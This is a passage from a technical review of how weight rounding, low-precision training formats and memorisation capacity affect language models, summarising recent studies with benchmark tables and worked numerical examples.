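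To separate the two causes, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate after different amounts of data, from 12 to 100 billion tokens. Quantisation damaged all the finished models about equally. Kumar and colleagues had used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually over the whole run, so a longer run also spends more steps at low rates. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used that schedule, the damage grew with the amount of data, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With a constant rate and a short final decay, the growth disappeared at 160 million parameters and slowed at 70 million. Kumar and colleagues had also found the growth when they used a linear decay on their smallest model, but a linear decay also takes longer in a longer run.

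The amount of data may still matter somewhat, since the growth at 70 million parameters slowed but did not stop, and the smaller model sees more tokens per parameter. But the original law can't be used to make forecasts for large models without accounting for the learning rate.

Curvature may explain this, because the damage from errors with no preferred direction grows with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace throughout training and found that it stayed flat at a constant learning rate and rose steeply as the rate decayed, much as the rounding damage did. A large learning rate makes the weights jump around too much to settle in a narrow valley. Once the rate falls, they can settle into one, which lowers the loss but makes it more sensitive to rounding errors. On this view, training uses up redundancy, mostly during the final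 decay.

This loss of redundancy is at least partly avoidable. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights from several points of the run, instead of lowering the rate. The averaged model was slightly worse at full precision than models whose rate was lowered, but better than all of them after rounding to 3 bits. Among models with a similar loss before rounding, those trained with higher learning rates also degraded less.

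Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain that averaging saved versions of a model's weights reduces random noise but makes the result lag behind the latest weights. Averaging ten saved versions equally cuts the variance of independent noise to 10%, with an average age of 4.5 saves. Weighting recent versions more heavily, on a linear scale, leaves 12.7% of the noise variance but reduces the average age to 3 saves. They predict that noise matters more with coarse rounding and lag matters more with fine rounding. In a 125-million-parameter model, the equal average was better at 2 bits and the linear one at 4, as predicted. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, their own averaging method beat two schedules with a falling learning rate, with the largest gain at 2 bits.

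In this theory, noise does harm by making the weights larger, which widens the quantisation grid. This mechanism is different from curvature. Both may operate, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

### Abilities that the averages hide

Kumar and colleagues measured only loss. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such laws don't account for how differently rounding affects different kinds of knowledge. The ternary Qwen3-4B is a clear example of this difference. For each test, Malik and colleagues calculated how much of the original model's lead over a baseline (guessing, or always giving the most common answer) remained.

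| Test | Original | Ternary | Share of the lead retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a given passage | 84.7% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation | 59.5% | 52.9% | 80.6% |
| WinoGrande: working out what a pronoun refers to | 66.0% | 61.6% | 72.3% |
| ARC-Easy: school science | 78.9% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 68.5% | 51.0% | 59.7% |
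| ARC-Challenge: harder school science | 54.0% | 38.6% | 43.8% |

Like pruned models, the model kept most of its ability to use a passage in front of it but lost much more on questions it had to answer from memory. Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since performance fell more on the harder science questions than on the easier ones. None of these tests isolates rare facts, which are probably the most fragile because few training examples reinforced them.

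Reasoning can suffer at 4 bits too. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B in NF4, a 4-bit format whose values are spaced to match a bell curve. When the model continued from its own unedited reasoning steps, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 88.3%, about tripling the error rate. This was one small model on one task, and larger models may lose less accuracy. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a stage of SmolLM3's training meant to add general reasoning skills greatly increased the damage from 3-bit rounding, while an earlier stage that extended the model to longer texts reduced it.

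That reduction doesn't show that rounded models handle long texts well. Lifar and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both measured perplexity on stretches of 2,048 tokens, which can't reveal whether a model fails to use information from 50,000 tokens earlier. Long texts also fill the key-value cache, which engineers may want to round as well. In Kumar and colleagues' training runs, moderate rounding of the cache did little harm, but the harm grew very quickly at around 4 to 5 bits.

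Rounding may also undo deliberate changes to a model. "Unlearning" is further training meant to make a model forget specific material, such as private data, and developers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities. If unlearning shifts each weight by 0.0005 and the rounding step is 0.02, only about one weight in 40 rounds to a different value than it would have without unlearning. The forgetting may still survive, because the weights that do change move by a whole step, which preserves the average shift. But a test at full precision can't establish that the material is still gone after rounding, so developers have to test the rounded model as well.

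## Training with low-precision numbers

Training changes each weight in many tiny steps, and rounding the weight after each step can cancel every one of these changes. Some of the arithmetic in training therefore needs higher precision than the finished network does, because a finished network's weights are rounded only once.

### How rounding erases small updates

Just above 1.0, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0078 apart. If a weight is 1.0 and a training step adds 0.001, the sum rounds back to 1.0. A hundred such steps therefore leave the weight at 1.0, when they should have raised it to 1.1.

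Rounding a finished model's weights to bf16 does little harm because it changes each weight by at most 0.4%. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) points out that rounding during training discards updates to the same weights in the same direction for many steps, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

The gaps between BF16 values grow with the size of the weight, so larger weights need larger updates to change. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), an update disappears if it is smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some updates of up to 1/256 of the weight disappear too. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.000025, any weight larger than about 0.013 should therefore stay unchanged. In π0.5, a model that controls robots,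 rounding erased even more updates than this suggests, between 96.7% and 99.7% of those to the BF16 weights. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) had already found that rounding could cancel more than 80% of the updates in the later part of training.

### Master weights and stochastic rounding

The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of every weight in FP32. At each step the computer rounds the master weights to BF16, calculates the gradients with the rounded copy, and applies the update to the master weights. In the example, the master weight keeps every update, rising to 1.001, 1.002, 1.003 and 1.004. The BF16 copy stays at 1 until the master weight reaches 1.004, which rounds to 1.0078.

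The delay can be long. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning with FP32 master weights. At each step, more than 99.4% of its BF16 weights stayed the same. The master copy also takes up memory, 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

Stochastic rounding avoids the need for a second copy by rounding each number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Since 1.001 lies about 13% of the way from 1.0 to 1.0078, it becomes 1.0078 about 13% of the time and 1.0 otherwise, which gives 1.001 on average. After a hundred updates of 0.001, the weight averages the correct 1.1, with a typical error of 0.03. A third method, Kahan summation, saves the amount lost to rounding in another 16-bit number and adds that amount to the next update.

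### A fine-tuned model that lost its fine-tuning

Updates can also disappear after training, when developers convert a model for release. *Lost in the BF16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) describes such a case in ternary language models. During training, these models store a high-precision number for each ternary weight. The ternary weight is 0 if the number's absolute value is below a threshold, set at half the average absolute value in its weight matrix. Above the threshold, the weight is −1 or +1, depending on the number's sign. The developers' export software first rounds the high-precision numbers to BF16 and then converts them to ternary values. If fine-tuning has moved a number just past the threshold, rounding can return it to its earlier value, and the ternary weight then reverts too.

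Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-E-1B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at a low learning rate. With the ternary weights from training, the model solved 58.8% of the problems and gave its answers in the required format. After the documented export, it solved 0.8%. Fine-tuning had changed about four million weights from zero to −1 or +1, and rounding to BF16 reversed 96% of these changes.

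Much of this collapse came from the format of the answers. Under a more lenient rule, which accepts the last number in the text as the answer, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 47.1%, still 23 points above the model's score before fine-tuning. For BitNet b1.58 2B-4T, a ternary model from Microsoft, saving in BF16 lowered the strict score by 28 points but raised the lenient score by 8.

Sahai and colleagues chose the low learning rate to study this effect. Falcon-E's developers document a rate 160 times as high. At that rate, rounding reversed only 0.6% of the changes and the export made no detectable difference to accuracy, though the fine-tuned model scored only 16% before the export. Writing the trained ternary values directly into the released file also solved the problem.

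When the master weights were stored in BF16 instead of FP32 throughout fine-tuning, all of the roughly two billion ternary weights in the Microsoft model ended at their starting values, as did all but one in Falcon-E. With simulated stochastic rounding, the ternary weights did change, and both models met the test for scoring no more than four points below FP32 training.

### Pretraining in four bits

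Developers accept these difficulties because low-precision arithmetic is faster. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones, and the 4-bit numbers take about half the memory. FP8 training is already common. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained with 4-bit numbers.

An NVFP4 number can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Each block of sixteen numbers shares one 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, and a single FP32 scale covers the whole matrix. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the scale is about 0.02, and the block can represent 0, ±0.01, ±0.02, ±0.03, ±0.04, ±0.06, ±0.08 and ±0.12.

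MXFP4, an open standard, uses the same sixteen codes as NVFP4, but its blocks hold 32 numbers and its scales must be powers of two. This restriction on scales can leave a block's largest number just above 3, where it rounds down to 3 and the codes for 4 and 6 go unused. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both formats, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss.

In "4-bit training", only the inputs to the matrix multiplications have four bits. Each layer needs one multiplication for its outputs, one to pass gradients back to the previous layer and one for the gradients of its own weights. NVIDIA rounds the inputs of all three to NVFP4 and adds up the products in higher precision. The master weights, the accumulated gradients and Adam's running averages stay in FP32.

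Gradients and weights need different kinds of rounding. Rounding to the nearest value would always set the smallest gradients to zero, so NVIDIA rounds gradients stochastically. On an evenly spaced grid, stochastic rounding has twice the mean squared error of rounding to the nearest value. This extra noise averages out over many steps when it is in the gradients, but errors in the weights distort the output immediately. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, stochastic rounding of the gradients kept training stable, but training diverged when NVIDIA applied it to the weights or to the activations, the values that pass between layers.

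The backward pass reads each weight matrix by columns instead of rows. If every sixteen consecutive weights shared a scale, the two passes would round the weights slightly differently, and the gradients would belong to a different network from the one that produced the output. NVIDIA avoids this by using one scale for each 16 × 16 square of weights. It also applies a random rotation to spread out outliers before computing the weight gradients.

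With this recipe, NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's until the learning rate began to fall, and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. It did better on GSM8K (92.3% against 89.1%) and worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%), a gap NVIDIA suspects is noise. The tests ran in BF16, so the scores show that 4-bit training works but don't measure how well the model performs with 4-bit weights.

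### Larger runs and the last 15% of layers

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several such recipes on an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Their best recipe combines parts of earlier ones. It picks the better of two scales for each block and replaces stochastic rounding of the gradients with a method based on random rotations, which is also correct on average but has smaller errors. After a trillion tokens, the training loss was less than 1.2% above that of BF16 for the 8-billion model and less than 0.81% above it for the 30-billion one. The gaps for NVIDIA's 2025 recipe were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger. These improvements are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but most of the differences in test scores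 are not.

Both models kept the last 15% of their layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. Earlier work had trained small models without high-precision layers, probably because the runs were too short for the problem to appear. The ranking of the recipes also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens.

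The loss gap widened again as the learning rate fell, as it had in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues had found that finished models become more sensitive to rounding at the same stage, so both effects may come from the weights settling into a narrower valley of the loss.

NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end, 7% of its weight gradients were exactly zero. NVIDIA traced the cause in a smaller model, where NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 because it rounded very small values to zero. Switching that model back to BF16 brought the number down to the usual level. NVIDIA tried moving everything in the large model to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. This improved the loss but not the test scores, so NVIDIA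 kept NVFP4 to the end.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the method to 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. No BF16 model of that size existed for comparison, so NVIDIA copied the model at three points in training and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss. This probably understates the full effect of 4-bit training, since the copies had done nearly all their training in four bits. The main run also diverged at one point, but a BF16 copy diverged too, so the number format did not cause this.

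### Quantisation-aware training

Low-precision training reduces the compute required, whereas quantisation-aware training increases it somewhat to produce a model that works well with coarse weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that in quantisation-aware training the forward pass uses the rounded weights, while the backward pass runs in high precision and updates the master weights.

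Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient would never move the master weights. The straight-through estimator treats the slope as 1 and applies the rounded weight's gradient directly to the master weight. Suppose weights are rounded to whole numbers and a master weight is 0.4, which rounds to 0. If a larger weight would reduce the loss, steps of 0.03 take the master weight to 0.43, 0.46, 0.49 and 0.52, at which point the rounded weight jumps to 1. All the other weights can then adapt to the change. GPTQ can also adjust later weights to compensate for earlier rounding, but only within one layer and without using the whole model's loss.

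*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. After pretraining the model on 33 trillion tokens, DeepSeek used quantisation-aware training in the stage that teaches it to follow instructions and reason. It applied the method to the experts, whose weights take up much of the memory. At each step, the software rounds the FP32 master weights to MXFP4, then converts the result to FP8 for the calculation. The conversion loses nothing because FP8 has two more exponent bits than MXFP4, which can cover the differences between the blocks' scales. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its existing FP8 training software. During reinforcement learning, the model generates text using the 4-bit weights themselves, so it learns from the behaviour that users will later see.

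A master weight can also cause trouble if it lies close to the boundary between two grid values, because tiny updates can then flip the rounded weight back and forth. Engineers at the chip maker AMD saw this when they trained a 20-billion-parameter model in MXFP4. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes their simple fix. Every 200 steps, they compare how far each rounded weight has moved with how far its master has. If the ratio exceeds four, they set the master to the rounded value, in the middle of its rounding interval. This lowered the final loss from 3.3418 to 3.3350, halving the gap to the 3.3283 reached in BF16. The run was short, at about two billion tokens, and only simulated 4-bit arithmetic.

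### Ternary and one-bit weights

Quantisation-aware training also works with far coarser grids, such as ternary grids. About 42% of the weights in Microsoft's BitNet model are zero, according to *Sparse-BitNet* (2026). If the master weights followed a bell curve, rounding those below half the average size to zero would produce only 31% zeros, so training must have gathered more of them near zero.

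*Sparse-BitNet* also compares ternary and BF16 models with the same number of parameters, each trained on about 50 billion tokens. The fourth column below shows the difference in perplexity converted to bits. Accuracy is the average over five tests.

| Parameters | Perplexity, BF16 | Perplexity, ternary | Extra bits per token | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.91 | 25.99 | 0.25 | 56.8% | 53.9% |
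| 1.5 billion | 18.10 | 20.11 | 0.15 | 60.3% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 16.03 | 17.70 | 0.14 | 63.4% | 58.8% |

The gap in perplexity narrows as the models grow, but the gap in accuracy does not. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the activations, which the ternary models round to 8 bits. But the ternary models do much better per bit of memory. The ternary model with 3 billion parameters has a lower perplexity than the BF16 model with 1.5 billion, and at 1.58 bits per weight it needs about a fifth of the memory, ignoring the parts that stay in 16 bits.

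Ternary models also tolerate pruning better than BF16 models. Keeping only two of every four neighbouring weights throughout training raised perplexity by 5.7% in the smallest ternary model and by 18.8% in its BF16 counterpart. The pruned BF16 model still had a slightly lower (better) perplexity, at roughly 26 against 27.5.

Maskey and colleagues made the comparison at equal memory by training three models that each need about 7.8 gigabytes: one with 4 billion parameters in BF16, one with 12 billion at 4 bits and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. They chose the grid values by k-means clustering, which places them where the weights are concentrated, instead of spacing them evenly. Every 64 weights share a 16-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

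| | 4 billion, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| ARC-Challenge: harder school science | 41.2% | 49.2% | 50.7% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| HumanEval: programming | 12.8% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| IFEval: following instructions | 51.2% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| Tokens generated per second | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

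Both low-precision models beat the BF16 model on all twelve tests, and the 1-bit model was best on nine. But all three were trained on the same amount of text, so the 1-bit model used nearly eight times as much computation as the BF16 model. The comparison is fair for someone who wants the best model that fits in a fixed amount of memory, but less so for someone paying for the training.

Maskey and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to smaller models, which had 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and were trained on up to 50 billion tokens. They used the weight part of Kumar and colleagues' formula for effective parameters, N_eff = N (1 − e^(−P/γ)), where P is the number of bits per weight.

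The fit gives γ = 3.32 for the k-means grid and 3.71 for evenly spaced values, so a weight on the k-means grid counts for more at the same number of bits. By this formula, a weight counts as 0.99 of a full parameter at 16 bits, 0.72 at 4.25 bits and 0.31 at 1.25 bits. The three models in the table then have 4.0, 8.7 and 9.7 billion effective parameters. This agrees well with the test results, where the two low-precision models are close together and far ahead of the 16-bit model.

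Maskey and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed amount of memory, the best choice is the lowest precision that still trains stably. The scaling law is weak evidence for this, because its formula would have made the fewest bits look best on any data. Effective parameters per bit of memory are proportional to (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, which falls as the precision P rises, whatever the value of γ. The direct comparison is better evidence, but it showed little gain from going from 4 bits to 1 bit.

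### A coarse grid for the weights, finer numbers for the search

Good settings of the weights evidently exist on very coarse grids, but training needs higher precision to find them. The extra bits of a master weight record how far it has moved towards the next value on the coarse grid, and the finished model doesn't need them. DeepSeek-V4 uses only the 4-bit versions of its expert weights when answering users. For models trained with ordinary rounding, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* recommends releasing the BF16 weights and warns against releasing an FP16 version without new tests, presumably because the model was run with weights rounded to BF16 during training.

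Low-precision weights can work well without matching higher-precision ones. The 4-bit models end up with a loss about 1% worse than their BF16 counterparts, and the ternary models fall further behind. Either the grid contains no better solution, or training fails to find it. One of NVIDIA's experiments with the 12-billion-parameter model suggests that the grid is the main cause. After 8.2 trillion tokens, NVIDIA switched the forward pass to BF16 and left the gradients in four bits, and the gap to FP8 shrank from 1.5% to 0.5%. Switching only the backward pass didn't produce a similar improvement. Coarse weights and activations therefore accounted for most of the gap, and coarse gradients for less of it.

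It is harder to explain why training diverges when the last layers are also in NVFP4. NVIDIA found that the weight gradients in these layers have unusually large rounding errors, which suggests that the difficulty is in finding good weights during training. Agrusa and colleagues suspect instead that four bits cannot represent what these layers need, because better treatment of the gradients did not prevent the divergence.

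One-bit models suggest that the last layers can tolerate coarse weights, and that the problem is probably 4-bit activations or gradients. Maskey and colleagues rounded the weights of every layer between the embeddings and the output projection, including the last ones, but left activations and gradients in high precision. Training remained stable. Their run covered only 150 billion tokens, half as many as the 8-billion-parameter NVFP4 model took to diverge, but BitNet b1.58 2B-4T, which has ternary weights throughout its linear layers, trained on 4 trillion.

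Some of the other exceptions have little to do with redundancy. NVIDIA kept one group of layers in Nemotron 3 Super in BF16 because rounding them would have saved almost no time, and put another group in 8 bits because too many of its values became zero in NVFP4. AMD's engineers exempted the routers, which assign tokens to experts, because a tiny error there can send a token to a different expert. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, 16% of the linear layers stayed in BF16 during training, so if all the layers are about the same size, the weights in its multiplications averaged 6.3 bits instead of 4.5.

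## How many bits of information a trained network holds

An 8-billion-parameter model can run on 4-bit weights, which take up 32 billion bits. An untrained network of the same design takes up as many, so file size doesn't show how much information a network holds. A network's memorisation capacity is the most data that training can make it store. The amount it has actually learned also depends on its training data, and may be far less. Its description length is the number of bits needed to rebuild it.

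### Measuring capacity with random strings

It is hard to tell how much of an ordinary text a model has memorised, because the model can predict many words from general rules. A model that can multiply may give the right value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen it. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Since no string helps to predict another, a model can do better than chance only by memorising them.

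They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps, then used each model to compress its own training data. If the model assigns a token a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes 1 bit instead of 11, so the model holds 10 bits about that token. For N strings,

memorised bits = N × 704 − bits needed with the model's help

Models memorised small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the total number of bits memorised levelled off. A model's capacity is the highest total it reached at any data size. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, this was 25.1 million bits, the information in about 36,000 complete strings.

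Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The average over sixteen designs was 3.51 bits per parameter in BF16, and a line fitted to the results gave 3.64. Training in FP32 raised the average only to 3.83, so sixteen extra bits of precision let each parameter store only about a third of a bit more. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

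On real text, Morris and colleagues counted only the bits a model saves in encoding the text beyond those saved by a reference model trained on more data. This "unintended memorisation" first rose as the training set grew, then fell as the model learned general patterns. With enough text and no duplicates, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than unseen passages. A language model can therefore hold a lot of information while retaining very little about an average passage.

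### Facts and repetition

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a model stores as facts it can use to answer questions. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and described them in randomly chosen English sentences. Given the number of possible values for each attribute, specifying a person takes about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. They used a model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored.

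GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of the people described in its training data. Llama and Mistral designs also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 appearances, as did models without feed-forward layers.

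When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages raised this to half.

These experiments also show that a network full of facts has less redundancy than ordinary language models seem to. When Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ to round the weights to 8 bits, the models kept their 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but at 4 bits they kept only 0.7 bits. Newer rounding methods might preserve more.

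Two measurements from 2026 are lower than these. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, trained to memorise random labels. They used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both hinder memorisation, and this probably explains much of the difference.

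Song and Ye also found that memorising takes much longer as a model fills up. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels need a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they need half. Capacity did not determine what the models learned. On modular division problems, models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers often learned the general rule straight away, because learning it was faster than memorising.

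In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences and estimated that the models store 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Some sequences appeared far more often than others, and the rarest appeared only about 40 times in the longer runs. However, the number of repetitions a model needs varies. When the researchers replaced all the sequences halfway through training, the models memorised the new ones faster than the old, and the largest one-layer model learned some of them after a single presentation.

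| Study | Data | Times each item appeared | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | Many (a million steps of 2,048 strings) | 3.5 in BF16, 3.8 in FP32 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 100 | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000, with dropout and weight decay | 0.8 |
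| Nguyen and colleagues | Random sequences of bits | About 40 to 4 million | 0.5 to 1 |

The highest figure is the best evidence of how much the weights can hold, because a lower figure may only mean that training was too short or discouraged memorising.

### Does capacity grow exponentially with width?

All these studies found, or assumed, that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, report that it grows exponentially with a transformer's width d, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object), with three relations, and looked for the narrowest network that got every fact right. They tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier studies and showed each fact up to 40,000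 times. The minimum width for N facts was

d ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

so going from 45 facts to 49,920 raised it only from about 3 to 19.

The result looks less surprising given that most of the information must be in the network's embedding table, which holds a list of d numbers for every token. The paper follows a common convention and leaves this table out of its main parameter count. Without the table, the network of width 19 has 4,617 parameters. Each object in its data is one of 16,640 entities and takes 14 bits, so the 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 per parameter. Even an FP32 parameter has only 32 bits, so the 4,617 parameters could store at most 21% of the information, and at least 79% must be in the embedding table.

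The table grows with the data because every entity is a separate token, and here it contains about 316,000 numbers. The 19 numbers for each entity would have to hold the 42 bits that specify its three objects, or only 2.2 bits per number. Basareh and colleagues count every parameter and get 2.18 bits per parameter for this network, and between 2.0 and 2.2 for all their data sets with 1,560 facts or more.

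Another of their experiments confirms that the table matters. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192 by using fewer entities and more relations. With a smaller table, the minimum width rose from 6 to 45. Capacity, counting every parameter, was 2.2 bits per parameter for the largest vocabulary and 1.8 for the smallest. Capacity per parameter also changed little with depth. At a width of 8, a network with one layer memorised 730 facts and a network with sixteen layers memorised 4,850, which is about 2 bits per parameter in both cases.

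Capacity grows exponentially with width in these experiments only because each new entity adds its own row to the table. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and builds most names from several tokens, so making it slightly wider would not multiply the number of facts it can store.

Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts. But N random yes-or-no answers contain N bits, so each parameter would need about √N bits of precision. For a million facts, that is a thousand bits per parameter, far more than any number format in normal use provides.

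### Rare facts in released models

Researchers outside a lab can test how much a commercial model remembers, even though they can't count how often each fact appeared in its training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity, such as the year a museum was founded. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token.

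Newer models did not score measurably better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li concludes that better training can make a skill more compact, but a model has to store an arbitrary date in full. The scores are percentages of correct answers, not counts of bits, so they don't show how close the models are to their capacity.

### A short code for random-looking weights

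Suppose somebody trains a network with a billion parameters on three sentences. The weights start out random and still look random afterwards. In BF16 they fill 2 gigabytes, and lossless coding saves only about a third of that. A much shorter description would contain the program that generates the initial weights, its random seed, the training program and the three sentences. This might take a few kilobytes, and anyone who runs it with the same arithmetic gets back every weight exactly. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to explain why compressing the finished weights cannot reveal how little a network has learned.

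A file's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers look for codes that compress the file well, each of which gives an upper limit on the complexity.

The most direct approach describes the weights first and then the data with their help. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, define the length of this "two-part code" as the smallest value of

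L(θ) − log₂ Q_θ(data)

where L(θ) is the number of bits used to describe the weights θ, and Q_θ(data) is the probability that the network with these weights assigns to the data. Describing the weights more precisely lengthens the first part and usually shortens the second. But if L(θ) comes from rounding every weight, it grows with the number of weights whatever the network has learned.

Prequential coding transmits a trained network without describing its weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of training data using the network's predictions, both sides train on that batch, and they repeat this with the updated network for each later batch. The total message length is the sum of the training losses in bits, or the area under the loss curve. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

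This works well for three sentences but badly for a large data set, because the code must reproduce every unpredictable word. At 3.6 bits per token, a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens would need a 72-gigabyte code, more than four times the size of its BF16 file.

Researchers often subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the finished network from the total code length, and treat the remainder, called the regret, as the size of the model. Yang and colleagues point out that this is only a heuristic, since every bit of the code describes data rather than weights. They proved that the expected regret is still an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights if the network fits its training data almost exactly. The proof does not cover large language models, which don't fit their training data that closely.

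### Requential coding

The receiver can end up with a similar network without the exact training text, by training on other text with the same regularities. Requential coding sends only enough information to produce such text. It uses a "teacher" network that trains on real data and a "student" network that the code describes.

1. Sender and receiver agree on the student's initial weights, the training rule and a random seed.
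2. The sender trains the teacher a little further on real data. The receiver never gets the teacher.
3. The current student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. Both sides use the same seed, so they can produce the same list.
4. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its number.
5. Both sides train their copies of the student on this batch and return to step 2.

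The rule in step 4 favours batches to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. Apart from a small overhead, the number of the chosen batch takes an average of

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/P(x))

bits, where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to batch x. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two networks agree.

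For example, if the student assigns heads a probability of 1/2 in a coin toss and the teacher has learned that it is 3/4, requential coding uses 0.19 bits per toss (the divergence between the two), while prequential coding with the same student uses 1 bit. Once the student has also learned the right probability, it has nothing left to learn. Requential coding then uses almost no bits, but prequential coding still uses 0.81 bits per toss.

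Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's recent weights. They also occasionally reset the teacher's weights to the student's and retrained the teacher until it performed as well as before, which usually left it closer to the student.

The code lengths for requential coding were calculated without producing the code. The calculation takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Producing the code would mean searching through about 2^KL candidates for each batch, where KL is the batch's divergence in bits, and this is infeasible when the divergence is 1,000 bits. Smaller batches make the search easier but the code longer. Requential coding can therefore be used to prove that a short description exists, but it is not yet a practical file format.

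### Larger models with shorter codes

Compute-optimal language models get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, which takes about 20 training tokens per parameter. Qiu and colleagues encoded such models in roughly 1 bit per parameter, and larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. For models with 100 million parameters, requential coding used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding.

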